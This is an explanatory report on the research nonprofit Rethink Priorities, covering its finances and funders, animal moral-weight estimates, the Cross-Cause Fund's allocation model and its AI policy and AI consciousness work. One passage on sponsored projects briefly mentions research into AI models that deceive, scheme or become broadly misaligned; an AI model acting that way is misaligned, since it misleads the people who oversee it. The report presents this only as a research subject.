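# Rethink Priorities and its work on AI

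## What is Rethink Priorities, and who pays for it?

Rethink Priorities is a nonprofit research organisation that advises donors, charities and policymakers on where money and effort do the most good. Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford (then Peter Hurford) founded it in 2018. Its researchers have worked on subjects including hypertension, chicken farming, AI regulation and whether insects can suffer.

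The organisation grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. People in the movement divide giving into broad fields called cause areas. Global health and development includes mosquito nets and vaccines for people in poor countries. Animal welfare mostly means farmed animals, because there are so many of them. Work on global catastrophic risk is meant to prevent worldwide disasters, including human extinction, from causes such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war. Many who favour that work are longtermists, who think the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions now. Some donors also pay to build up the movement itself.

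A donor who accepts all this still has to choose between causes, which is hard because there is no agreed way to weigh a child's life against a hen's year outside a cage or a slightly lower chance of catastrophe. Davis and Wildeford thought too few organisations were doing cross-cause prioritisation, which means comparing specific giving opportunities from different cause areas on one scale. In practice, Rethink Priorities has done far more research within single cause areas than between them, in large part because of how its donors give.

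### Growth and contraction

Rethink Priorities started in January 2018 with a staff of two, as a project of Rethink Charity, an EA group that Wildeford had co-founded. By the end of the year it had a team of ten, a 2019 budget of $447,000 and a plan to spend most of its time on animals. It became independent in the spring of 2020, when it received its own tax-exempt status, according to Rethink Priorities' *Financial Statements & Independent Auditor’s Report* for 2022. Its spending rose from $2.0 million in 2021 to $7.7 million in 2022.

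Rethink Priorities had 58 permanent staff at the end of 2022, 32 of whom had joined that year (Rethink Priorities, 2022). A year later it had 72, plus close to 30 contractors, and estimated its 2023 spending at $11.4 million (Rethink Priorities, 2023). It had "60+ staff" in July 2024, when it announced that Davis would become sole chief executive. Davis and Wildeford, the two founders, had shared the job until then. Wildeford stayed on to work on AI projects and kept an advisory post at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that had developed out of Rethink Priorities' AI team. The organisation's current staff list, which is undated, has 43 names, including Wildeford's as co-founder.

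Some of that decline reflects whole teams leaving or closing. In 2023, AI took 23% of the organisation's resources, and "existential security", meaning work to prevent human extinction, took another 10%. The Institute was due to become a fully separate body in 2026, and existential security is no longer a department. Without those two items, the 2023 figure falls from $11.4 million to about $7.6 million, compared with an estimated $5.75 million for 2025. The remaining departments therefore shrank by roughly a quarter, rather than by half. Even that may overstate the decline, because the 2025 estimate leaves out some teams that the 2023 figure probably covered.

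### The budgets for 2025 and 2026

The estimate for 2025 comes from Rethink Priorities' *2026 Funding Opportunities*, a brochure for donors, which breaks it down by department:

| Department | Estimated 2025 expenses | Assets on 30 September 2025 | Room for more funding to end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare | $1,595,000 | $1,405,000 | $2,185,000 |
| Global Health and Development | $1,035,000 | $1,265,000 | $1,785,000 |
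| Worldview Investigations | $825,000 | $445,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Surveys and Data Analysis | $355,000 | $220,000 | $305,000 |
| AI Strategy | $25,000 | $15,000 | $525,000 |
| Core Operations | $1,915,000 | $1,590,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Total | $5,750,000 | $4,940,000 | $9,300,000 |

The $25,000 for AI Strategy, which was a new team, is less than half of one percent of the total, but it covers only part of the organisation's work on AI. Research on possible AI minds belongs to Worldview Investigations, the department that also does most of the cross-cause work. The table excludes the Institute's budget and the money that the organisation administers for outside AI groups.

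For 2026 the organisation set a core budget of $7.5 million, "assuming no growth". That is still $1.75 million more than the 2025 total, probably because the table for 2025 leaves out the fundraising team, the team that looks after outside projects and a new cross-departmental team. The $7.5 million excludes the Institute and the outside projects' own spending.

Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) lists income of $20.6 million and spending of $20.4 million for 2024. These totals are much larger than the $5.75 million for 2025, mostly because the accountants counted more in 2024. Rethink Priorities' *Transparency* page explains that the 2024 totals include every outside project that the organisation sponsors.

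### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest grantmaker in effective altruism. It recommends grants, and Good Ventures, a foundation, pays for many of them. Open Philanthropy's public database has an entry for each grant, such as *Rethink Priorities — Research Assistant and Expenses*, for $120,000 in July 2022. Some dates and smaller grants below are taken from Longterm Wiki, which copies the database in entries such as *Rethink Priorities — General and Research Support (2023)*.

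| Date | Purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Farm animal research, two years | $200,000 | Open Philanthropy, Longterm Wiki |
| April 2021 | Research contract on global health causes | $418,500 | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2022 | AI governance research, two years | $2,728,319 | Open Philanthropy, Longterm Wiki |
| June 2022 | Workshop on measuring animal welfare | $40,000 | Longterm Wiki |
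| July 2022 | Research assistant and expenses, global health | $120,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2022 | Research on animal sentience, two years | $468,004 | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2023 | Wider network of animal welfare scientists | $268,684 | Open Philanthropy, Longterm Wiki |
| February 2023 | Open access for a book on animals' moral weight | $15,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| April 2023 | AI governance, mainly hardware security | about $154,800 | Longterm Wiki |
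| September 2023 | Strategy workshop | $35,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| November 2023 | General support and global health research | $670,000 | Open Philanthropy, Longterm Wiki |
| January 2024 | Research programmes across the organisation | $2,100,000 | Good Ventures |
| January 2024 | Farm animal research, two years | $3,253,550 | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |
| April 2024 | Experiments on EA branding | $88,240 | Longterm Wiki |
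| 2024 | Strategy event for global health groups | $19,354 | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | Fish welfare conference | $42,054 | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | Surveys on the use of language models | $115,887 | Longterm Wiki |
| Probably 2025 | Global health team, three years | up to $1,500,000 | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures |

These come to about $12.2 million. The list is incomplete, because the database entries also mention support in March, July and September 2021 and in December 2022, but the amounts are not available here. Animals account for about $4.3 million of the total, AI for $3.0 million and global health for $2.7 million. Only two awards are at all general. Open Philanthropy spread the $2.1 million of January 2024 over five research programmes and the Institute, and an unknown part of the $670,000 was general support.

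The last row is a grant of "up to" $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for the global health team's general operations. Open Philanthropy has also offered to match unrestricted gifts to that team one for one, up to $400,000, through 2027. By late 2025 the team had received about $100,000 in qualifying gifts and pledges for another $150,000. The match may well be part of the $1.5 million, which would explain the "up to". The grant is dated to 2025 because of the match's end date.

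Rethink Priorities called Open Philanthropy its largest funder at the end of 2023 but gave no percentage. Open Philanthropy's dated grants from 2021 to 2024, excluding the research contract, total about $10.0 million. The audited accounts show $54.1 million in contributions over the same four years, so Open Philanthropy provided at least 18%. Its share of the organisation's own research budget is surely a good deal higher, because the $10.0 million leaves out several grants and the $54.1 million includes donations to outside projects.

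### Other donors, and the FTX question

The other large donors are hard to identify. Rethink Priorities publishes its 2024 tax return, *Form 990* (2025), without the schedule that lists contributors. The donors' own returns are public, and Grantable's *Rethink Priorities*, a profile compiled from them, lists $42.5 million in grants from 22 funders between 2020 and 2024. The largest funders were Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($21.0 million), Good Ventures Foundation ($6.9 million) and National Philanthropic Trust ($5.3 million). The first and third hold accounts for other donors and pay out on those donors' advice, so the $21.0 million could be Open Philanthropy's money, other people's, or a mixture. Clients are a smaller source of income and paid $1.9 million in fees in 2024.

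It is less clear whether the FTX Future Fund gave money to Rethink Priorities. The fund was the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, and had been a major donor to effective altruism. In the notes to its 2022 accounts, Rethink Priorities disclosed contributions received "directly and indirectly" from an unnamed entity that had entered bankruptcy. In July 2023, management saw no significant risk of having to return the money.

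Rethink Priorities returned $1.7 million to contributors in 2023 and $400,000 in 2024, and the accounts contain no explanation. The 2022 accounts list net assets of $10,376,130 at the end of the year, but the later accounts list $8,276,130 at the start of 2023. The difference is exactly $2.1 million, the sum of the two repayments. The accountants must therefore have taken this money out of the opening balance, which means the organisation had recorded it as income by the end of 2022. The obvious guess is that the repayments were a settlement with the FTX estate, but neither set of accounts names FTX. Rethink Priorities mentions the Future Fund only as a recipient of a report on whether large cash prizes encourage innovation.

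### A funder that is also a client

Most of the organisation's money is restricted, meaning the donor has named the project or field it must be spent on. In 2024, $16.5 million of the $18.0 million in contributions was restricted, though donations to outside projects raise that figure.

Researchers whose salaries depend on grants for specific subjects cannot easily drop a question that has stopped being interesting or take up a better one. Research that compares causes is the hardest to fund this way, because a donor who has already settled on farmed animals has little reason to pay for a study that might favor malaria nets. Rethink Priorities credits unrestricted gifts for several of its best-known lines of work, including its early research on AI consciousness and the Moral Weight Project, which estimates how much animals' welfare should count.

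Donors who give unrestricted money also influence how it is spent. Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $915,000 on insects, shrimps and other invertebrates through the end of 2026, all of it from earmarked gifts. Management had decided not to spend unrestricted money on invertebrates that year, partly because it had so little and partly because of the preferences of several key unrestricted donors.

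Open Philanthropy's position is more delicate, because it funds research, commissions it and then acts on it. It has said openly that it hoped the work under its 2021 contract would help it "investigate and prioritize across potential focus areas", and that it expected the research it funded in late 2023 to inform its own choice of causes. Between 2021 and mid-2023, Rethink Priorities' global health team finished 23 reports for five organisations, and Open Philanthropy commissioned 78% of them.

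There is no documented case of Rethink Priorities telling a funder what it wanted to hear, which is the usual worry about commissioned research, and Open Philanthropy would be wasting its own money if it paid for flattery about which health programmes work. But outsiders have limited means of checking. A little over half of the organisation's research was not public in 2023, because of client confidentiality or because nobody had time to prepare it for publication, and commissioned global health reports go through editing and approval with the client before they are published. The better-supported worry is that funders choose most of the questions, which gives them a great deal of influence even if they never change the findings. In 2025 the global health team spent only 5 to 10% of its time on research of its own choosing, and it hoped to reach 20% in 2026.

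Rethink Priorities largely concedes the point. In 2023 its managers wrote that relying heavily on a few donors limited the projects they could take on, and that losing one major donor's support, or its interest in their advice, would severely limit their impact. The organisation set targets of raising roughly $500,000 to $1.4 million from sources other than Open Philanthropy through the end of 2024. Its client list has since widened, and its 12 commissioned global health projects in 2025 included work for the Gates Foundation, the Packard Foundation and The Nature Conservancy in Alaska. Unrestricted funding has been slower to come, as the main institutional funders still do not usually provide it.

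Much of Rethink Priorities' role in the movement comes from doing commissioned research that grantmakers lack the time or staff to do themselves. It says it wrote a series of reports for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, that looked for health programmes as cost-effective as the top recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Other reports compared a year of life lost with a year of severe depression, or surveyed climate philanthropy. For the Gates Foundation in 2025, the team modelled the economic and health benefits of educating adolescent girls, and estimated how many people wider access to credit in East Africa could reach, and at what cost. It also wrote a guide for donors after the United States paused foreign aid in January 2025. The guide was independent work, so the team had to raise money for it first.

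### Sponsored projects

Rethink Priorities also acts as a fiscal sponsor, providing outside projects with legal status, payroll and administration. This lets a new research group accept tax-exempt grants and hire people without first setting up a charity. The projects pay fees that cover the cost of the service. In 2023 it supported 11 outside groups and initiatives, which spent $5.1 million between them.

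Rethink Priorities sponsored nine projects in 2025, according to its *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025). They include Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for deception and scheming, and Truthful AI, which studies truthfulness and deception in language models. Truthful AI also studies "emergent misalignment", where training a model on some narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. At the end of 2024, Rethink Priorities held $6.6 million for sponsored projects, including $1.9 million for Apollo, compared with $3.8 million in restricted money for its own departments.

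Rethink Priorities has legal control over the money of sponsored projects such as Apollo and Truthful AI, but it does not seem to control their research. It includes a project in its accounts when it has "variance power", meaning that it owns the funds and has the final say over their use. Apollo's balance is in the accounts, so Rethink Priorities evidently had that power over it. However, it described the groups it took on in 2023 as "unaffiliated", and it does not count sponsored projects' papers among its own outputs. Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, credits the sponsorship with good administrative support: fast hiring, competitive salaries, a visa and more time for research. Rethink Priorities should therefore not be credited with Apollo's results or blamed for them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, on the same list of nine, is a different case because it began as an in-house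 team.

### Influence and mistakes

Most of Rethink Priorities' claims about its own influence concern other funders' money. It estimated that its research in 2023 "directly informed" more than $10 million in grants, about as much as the organisation itself spent. For 2025 it claims to have enabled major funders "to more confidently deploy" almost $10 million for farmed animals in the European Union. Both phrases would still be accurate if a funder read a report, felt reassured and made exactly the grant it was already going to make. The totals do not show how much money went somewhere different because of the research, which is what a donor needs to know.

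Individual cases are more persuasive. Family Empowerment Media, a charity, asked the global health team to review its analysis of a possible new area of work, and has said that the team's input directly affected its decision. But a few such testimonials, selected by Rethink Priorities, are not enough to estimate the effect of its work as a whole.

Its managers have been fairly frank about their mistakes. They think the biggest early one was publishing research without a plan for how each project would influence anyone, and doing too little to measure whether it did. They also count the PriorityWiki, a 2018 attempt to summarise existing research on priorities, as a failure. It needed a large volunteer effort that they were poorly equipped to run, and they doubt it would have been very useful even if it had worked. Several studies went on too long and would have done more good if released earlier.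 The managers also wish they had had better project management before the hiring of 2022.

Measuring its impact has been Rethink Priorities' most persistent problem. For 2019 the founders set a modest, verifiable goal that at least four funders, each giving $50,000 or more that year, would cite the research as a factor in their decisions. They also planned a formal annual survey of large donors. By 2023 the organisation was tracking its impact internally but, for lack of time, had published less of the results than it had intended. In late 2025 it said it was developing a system to evaluate its downstream effects and planned to present results in 2026. No such evaluation appeared to be public by early December 2026.

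## How does it compare help for people, animals and future generations?

Rethink Priorities started its animal research with animals most donors had never considered. In one early project, researchers studied whether invertebrates such as insects, crabs and snails are sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or pain. Nobody can test that directly, so they searched the scientific literature for about 50 possible signs of it, such as whether an animal nurses a wound or learns to avoid something harmful. They also checked for these signs in plants and single-celled organisms, because a sign that appears in a plant is poor evidence of sentience.

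Rethink Priorities later studied how people raise and kill shrimps, fish and insects on farms. It has estimated that farms kill about 440 billion shrimps a year, several times the number of chickens. Its recent work on fish concerns electrical stunning, which should make a fish unconscious before slaughter. In many studies, researchers only check whether the fish has stopped moving, but a paralysed fish may still feel pain. According to an April 2026 note in the EA Newsletter, Rethink Priorities considers the evidence cautiously encouraging for rainbow trout but weaker for gilthead seabream and European seabass. It wants better evidence and implementation, and does not oppose the industry's existing commitments.

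Research like this can help a donor choose between two fish projects. It is no help in choosing between fish and children.

### The Moral Weight Project

From 2021, the philosopher Bob Fischer led the Moral Weight Project, an attempt to fill that gap. The team estimated each species' welfare range, the difference between the best and worst an animal can feel at any one moment, with the human range set at 1.

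The estimates depend on some large assumptions. The team assumed hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of good and bad feelings, so an animal that lacks friendships or plans misses only the pleasure they would bring. It also assumed that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them. Under these assumptions, an animal's moral weight (how much a unit of its welfare counts compared with a unit of a human's) depends only on whether it can feel and how intensely.

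The work then went in four stages:

1. The researchers reviewed the evidence on more than 90 traits in 11 farmed species. The traits included responses to painkillers, anxiety-like behaviour and various kinds of learning. For each species and trait they judged how likely it was that the animal had it.
2. They built several models that turn a list of traits into a welfare range. The simplest scores an animal by the share of the traits it has, while others give more weight to traits closely tied to pleasure and pain.
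3. They ran the models thousands of times. In each run the computer drew at random, using the probabilities from the first stage, which traits the animal had.
4. They estimated the probability that the species is sentient and multiplied the welfare range by it. An animal with a range of 0.06 and a 50% chance of sentience would end up at 0.03.

The team published these results in January 2023:

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
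|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The outer columns matter at least as much as the medians, which people usually quote. A shrimp may feel nothing, or it may feel more intensely than a person, and the method cannot rule out either. The figures also do not mean that a year of a hen's life is worth a third of a human year. To value a cage-free campaign, a donor would also need to know how far the cage lowers a hen's welfare within its welfare range, and for how long.

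Fischer's book *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024) gives different figures, which appear to be higher for shrimps. Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the organisation's animal work, found that the book's welfare ranges are roughly proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power 0.188. He puts shrimps at about a millionth of the human neuron count, so his formula gives them a welfare range of about 0.07, more than twice the 2023 median. Under this formula, a millionfold difference in neurons produces only a thirteenfold difference in welfare range.

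In 2025 Fischer wrote that the models were never meant for plants, nematodes or microorganisms, and that insects are close to the limit of what he will act on.

### Risk and the length of the future

A second body of work, the CURVE series of late 2023, dealt with future generations. Many longtermists argue that preventing human extinction should take priority over everything else, because the future could hold so many people that even a tiny reduction in risk is worth more than any number of mosquito nets. The argument relies on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The CURVE researchers examined how the argument changes for a donor who dislikes risk.

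The answer depends on which of the study's three kinds of risk aversion the donor has. Some people mainly want to avoid the worst states of the world, and for them work to prevent extinction looks better than before. Others dislike the thought that their money will achieve nothing or do harm. For them, such work looks much worse, because a grant with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe will almost certainly achieve nothing. A third group distrusts bets whose probabilities nobody knows, which also counts against most extinction work. Corporate campaigns to free hens from cages were good value under nearly all the reasonable types and levels of risk aversion in the study.

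The length of the future matters just as much. If the risk of extinction stays at 5% a century for ever, humanity can expect about 20 more centuries, so surviving this one secures a fairly modest future. If the risk soon falls to 0.1% and stays there, humanity can expect about 1,000 more centuries. The usual case for work to prevent extinction therefore depends on a "time of perils", a dangerous period now followed by a long safe one. David Bernard also argued in the series that forecasts get less reliable the further ahead they reach, so a careful forecaster should shrink estimates of distant benefits towards zero. Work to prevent extinction can still rank first after these adjustments, but the size of the future is not enough on its own to justify that ranking.

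The CRAFT series followed in 2024 with two tools that let donors work through these questions themselves. The Portfolio Builder splits a budget between causes according to the user's views on cost-effectiveness and risk. In the Moral Parliament, imaginary delegates represent different moral theories. Each theory gets seats in proportion to the user's credence in it (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1), and the user picks a rule for settling disagreements.

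Davis (2025) concluded in *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* that the philosophical evidence is too weak to justify great confidence in any one cause. This is convenient for an organisation that works on all of them, though it follows fairly naturally from the earlier results.

### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) began applying these ideas to other people's money. Its Cross-Cause Fund pools donations and divides them among eight existing funds, charging no fee. Two work on global health (GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund) and three on animals (the EA Animal Welfare Fund and two run by the Navigation Fund). The other three are an AI fund and a nuclear weapons fund from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and Sentinel Bio, which covers biological risks.

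A computer model sets the split. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* page describes four steps.

The first is to estimate what each fund achieves per dollar, in units that suit its work, such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering averted. Rethink Priorities runs thousands to millions of simulations to produce a range of possible results. The estimates require a lot of judgement. For cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities started with two estimates for The Humane League, an animal charity. Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews animal charities, had estimated that the League helped between 2 and 44 hens per dollar. The League's own estimate was 2 hens, not counting the reforms it had speeded up. Rethink Priorities multiplied that by between 6 and 15 to account for the speed-up, then cut it by 70% because extra money probably achieves less than past spending did. It gave the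 two estimates equal weight and arrived at about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

The upper end of the range was originally 22. In the discussion under Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, a post about the first payments, Grilo asked where the range came from, and the organisation found and fixed a typing error. He also asked why only the League's figure had been reduced, when the evaluator's figure was also an average of past spending. That looks like a good point, and the organisation agrees that it needs better estimates of what the next dollar would achieve.

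The second step is to define worldviews, each of which combines moral and factual assumptions with an attitude to risk and is assigned a credence. The model had 14 at launch. A worldview sets how much an hour of a hen's suffering counts compared with an hour of a human's, how far to trust extreme results, and how much weight to give effects in each of six periods, the last beginning 500 years from now. Five of the original 14, with a combined credence of 30%, gave no weight to effects more than 100 years away.

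In the third step, the model applies each worldview to each fund's range of results and reduces that range to a single score. The fourth step, aggregation, turns the conflicting scores into one budget. The model allocates an assumed $200 million in $2 million portions and lowers a fund's score as it receives money, because the best opportunities are funded first. It does this under several aggregation methods and averages the results, weighted by the team's credence in each method.

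Rethink Priorities has revised the model considerably since May. It has cut the aggregation methods from nine to six and changed the common unit from a year of human life to a year of human disability. It has also separated the chance that an animal matters at all from how much it matters if it does. A cautious donor might treat a chicken that has a 50% chance of feeling pain differently from one that certainly feels half as much as a person, because helping the first might achieve nothing. The team has also split the time discount into one for effects that fade and one for "cluelessness", where nobody can say whether the distant effects are good or bad.

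### Why the aggregation method matters

An invented example shows how much depends on the fourth step. Suppose that for every $1,000, fund H averts 10 years of human disability and fund C averts 1,000 years of hen suffering. Under one worldview, with a credence of 0.6, a year of hen suffering counts as 0.001 of a year of human disability. Under the other, with a credence of 0.4, it counts as 0.1. Neither fund has diminishing returns.

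| | Fund H | Fund C |
|---|---|---|
| Score if a hen-year counts 0.001 (credence 0.6) | 10 | 1 |
| Score if a hen-year counts 0.1 (credence 0.4) | 10 | 100 |
| Expected score | 10 | 40.6 |
| Share if the highest expected score takes all | 0% | 100% |
| Share if each worldview controls its own part of the budget | 60% | 40% |
| Average of the two methods | 30% | 70% |

The expected score for C is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 100, or 40.6. C therefore gets the whole budget under the first method, although H scores ten times as high as C under the likelier worldview. A single worldview can determine the result against all the others if its scores are very large. If each worldview instead gets a share of the money equal to its credence, H gets 60%.

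The real model uses more elaborate methods than these, such as Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the worldviews' gains. A simple version, with each gain weighted by credence and counted from zero, gives H about 62%. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* page explains that the team favours bargaining methods because they stop one extreme view from taking over the budget.

That is a reasonable preference, but in the example, switching from one defensible method to another moves 60% of the money, even though the facts about hens and people stay the same.

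### How it treats AI

AI is both one of the causes the fund supports and a reason to doubt the model's estimates for all the others. A campaign that would produce results in 2036 may achieve little if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives first.

At launch, the model cut the scores of every fund outside AI by 40%. Davis said he chose that number using his own judgement, after informally asking several people, some of them at AI labs. The current version gives each fund its own multiplier. A multiplier below 1 means AI will probably make the fund less effective, and one above 1 means AI will help it, perhaps by speeding up research. The model separately accounts for the chance that extinction cuts a fund's work short.

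One commenter thought the launch split gave too much to ordinary animal projects, given how fast AI was moving. Davis answered that raising the discount to 90% would not send much more money to AI. It would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount also applied to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons.

This is surprising, since going from 40% to 90% makes every other fund six times less effective. In the invented example, making fund C six times less effective lowers its expected score to about 6.8, so the first method gives H the whole budget. But when each worldview controls its own share, nothing changes, because the hen-friendly worldview still scores C at about 17 against 10. In the real model, some worldviews also give no weight to the far future or penalise long shots, and no plausible AI discount will make them favour AI safety. For a donor who thinks transformative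 AI is close, the exact discount matters less than how much credence to give those worldviews.

### The split, and the first payments

At launch, Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* allocated 46% of its money to animal welfare, with 13% for the EA Animal Welfare Fund and 33% for the two Navigation funds. It allocated the other 54% to global health and catastrophic risks. These percentages date from 18 May 2026, and the fund's home page gives the current split. Rethink Priorities is less confident in the division among AI, nuclear and biological risks than in the rest of the split, because that division depends on guesses about how likely each risk is to end civilisation.

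Animals still get a relatively large share because, according to Rethink Priorities, there are so many of them, some ways of helping them are very cheap, and the results are easier to observe than those of preventing a catastrophe. Global health also keeps a share, partly because its funds can absorb more money before extra donations do less good.

Maja Nenadov Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution was more than $700,000. If the launch split still applied, about $320,000 of that went to animals.

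The sum is less than half of one $2 million portion, and the model allocates a hundred of these, or $200 million in total. A donor with only $700,000 might do better to give it all to whichever fund scores highest at the start, before returns diminish. Rethink Priorities replies that each gift is part of a "megadonor", so the split should suit the whole pool. That reasoning holds if other donors give the best funds enough for returns to diminish, but then the right split depends on what those donors are doing, and Rethink Priorities admits that it does not model such interactions well.

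Donors who disagree with the assumptions can use the Donor Compass, a free online tool that runs the same kind of model on their own views. The basic version has four main questions, and an advanced mode shows all the inputs. Anyone giving more than $500,000 to the fund can submit a preferred split.

### Neurons, shrimps and soil

Grilo's main complaint is about the Compass's first question, which asks how much animals matter. The lowest answer is that only humans matter, and the next counts a shrimp at 0.1% of a human. Grilo thinks a reasonable person could make welfare proportional to neurons, which would put a shrimp at 0.0001%, a thousand times lower. He named several people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, who he thinks would fit neither answer.

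Davis replied that the quiz is a simplification, shaped by feedback from early testers, and that people with detailed views should use the advanced mode. That is a fair point, but many users will only ever see the quiz, and several informed people hold a view that falls between its two lowest answers. A fifth option would be easy to add. Rethink Priorities has a better answer to the underlying question. It has argued since 2022 that neuron counts are a poor stand-in for moral weight, because a bigger brain may do more things without making pain any worse.

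Grilo also argues in the opposite direction. Hens outside cages need a different amount of feed from caged hens, which changes how much land farmers plough and therefore how many ants and termites live in the soil. Using the welfare ranges in Fischer's book, he estimates that these effects are much larger than the benefit to the hens, but he does not know whether they are good or bad. Laura Duffy, who works on the model, replied that Rethink Priorities has no sound way to estimate such side effects consistently across all causes. Grilo pointed out that the model includes effects more than 500 years away, which are hardly more certain.

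In defence, Duffy said that researchers already have frameworks for extinction risk, and that most people at least agree extinction would be bad. She also conceded that the model assumes a time of perils, partly to keep the calculations manageable and partly because the view is common in the field. This assumption is probably the most important weakness in the treatment of future generations. CURVE had identified how risk changes over time as one of the main things the case for extinction work depends on, and the fund's model then adopted the version most favourable to that work. Including worldviews that ignore the far future limits the effect of this assumption but does not correct the estimate.

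### Who built the model, and who gets the money

Nick Laing, another regular commenter, praised the quality of the work but worried that the researchers' backgrounds could have unintentionally biased the results, since the project involved perhaps hundreds of judgement calls. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank the researchers' interests. By his account, half of them had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health.

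Davis agreed that no organisation in effective altruism, including his own, is unbiased on this question, and gave that as the reason for publishing the assumptions. But he said Laing was wrong about the people involved. Carmen van Schoubroeck, who led the project, had started out in global health research, and Davis himself had founded a global health charity. He asked critics to point to specific inputs they thought were wrong.

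Laing had understandably taken his list from the Worldview Investigations team, which the fund's website linked to. The site now describes the project team as "drawn mostly from" that team and one other. Davis is right that a bad input is better evidence of bias than a CV. Still, few outsiders have time to check every input, and the detailed sensitivity analysis that would show which ones matter was not ready at launch. The fund's question page still lists it as in preparation.

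Of the eight funds that Rethink Priorities supports, all but Sentinel Bio belong to organisations that have paid it. Coefficient Giving, the Navigation Fund, Longview Philanthropy and the EA Animal Welfare Fund have all given Rethink Priorities grants. Coefficient Giving, which houses the Lead Exposure Action Fund, has also paid it for research, and so has GiveWell. One current Rethink Priorities staff member advises the EA Animal Welfare Fund, Davis used to be one of that fund's managers, and two former employees work at the Lead Exposure Action Fund.

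Rethink Priorities discloses the grants and contracts on the fund's website. Davis confirmed the former jobs after Laing raised some of them. He said that nobody outside the organisation had helped choose the funds, and that earlier research on lead had helped the team assess the fund that works on it. The staff member who advises the animal fund takes no part in its decisions about Rethink Priorities.

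In a field this small, an experienced research group would struggle to find good funds it had never dealt with, and nothing suggests that any fund was included because of a past grant. But the organisation chooses the funds, estimates how good they are partly from information they supply, and may apply to them for money again. An outside review of the eight estimates would resolve more of the doubt than further disclosure could.

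## What has it done about AI policy and possible AI minds?

Rethink Priorities' policy researchers study what governments should do about powerful AI systems, while its philosophers and modellers study whether such systems could have minds and how they should behave when making decisions for people. The policy work is confusing to follow because three bodies have had nearly the same name.

### Three policy teams

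The original AI Governance and Strategy team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which aims to reduce the risks of developing and deploying frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. According to Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, IAPS does long research projects and writes briefings for decision-makers who need an answer soon.

Computer chips have been a subject throughout. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant to the original team was mainly for hardware security. The IAPS memo *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips* covers gaps in American export controls and their enforcement, and lists measures the government could take immediately. The paper *Differential Automation* sets out a strategy for directing enough of the research and development that AI models make possible towards safety and security. IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future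 in a World With Powerful AI* features both the memo and the paper, along with a broader memo on frontier AI policy. It is unclear whether any of the three has changed a law or a company's behaviour.

Open Philanthropy recommended $2,916,898 for IAPS's salaries and running costs, apparently in January 2024, and added $828,049 that April (Open Philanthropy, 2024). Together with the grants made under Rethink Priorities' own name, these bring Open Philanthropy's known support for the organisation's AI work to about $6.7 million, well above its known support for the animal work.

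Rethink Priorities has said that it and IAPS both expected to achieve more apart, partly because they needed different operational support. In the latest dated statement, from late 2025, Rethink Priorities still described the separation as upcoming. IAPS's undated *Governance* page describes IAPS as fiscally sponsored by Rethink Priorities and accountable to its board. IAPS does have its own leadership. *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*, which IAPS probably published in the second half of 2025, announced that Marron, who had worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department, would become executive director. Wildeford, who co-founded IAPS, became its chief strategy officer.

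While preparing to part with one AI team, Rethink Priorities started another, the AI Strategy team. It explained that IAPS concentrates on policy in Washington, which leaves other work undone, such as helping new groups get started. In a job advertisement, *AI Strategy Team Lead* (deadline 8 February 2026), it sought someone to find gaps among the organisations preparing for transformative AI, write short analyses for funders and policymakers, and help launch projects. The leader would also raise money and manage analysts "in time", so the team probably had few other members, if any. The salary of $120,000 to $200,000 was several times the team's estimated spending for 2025. It is unclear whether Rethink Priorities filled the post or what the team has produced since.

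### The Digital Consciousness Model

Rethink Priorities studies possible AI minds through its AI Cognition Initiative, which it launched in 2025, according to *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the field. The initiative's main product so far is the Digital Consciousness Model, which estimates how strongly the evidence suggests that a given system is conscious. *First-ever systematic, probabilistic benchmark of AI consciousness* (Moret and Percy) announced the model as "the first comprehensive scientific framework" for this purpose. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) more modestly calls it an early proof of concept.

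"Conscious" here means having subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be the system. Scientists and philosophers disagree about what produces this, so the model runs 13 "stances" side by side. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which holds that consciousness depends on a central store that broadcasts selected information to specialised parts of the mind. Others are rules of thumb. One is based on whether dealing with the system feels like dealing with a person, and another on how closely the system resembles living organisms.

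The calculation runs from specific facts up to an overall probability:

1. Experts estimate the probability that the system has each of 206 indicators. These include whether it consists mainly of carbon-based molecules, whether it represents itself differently from other agents, and whether it can solve unfamiliar visual puzzles.
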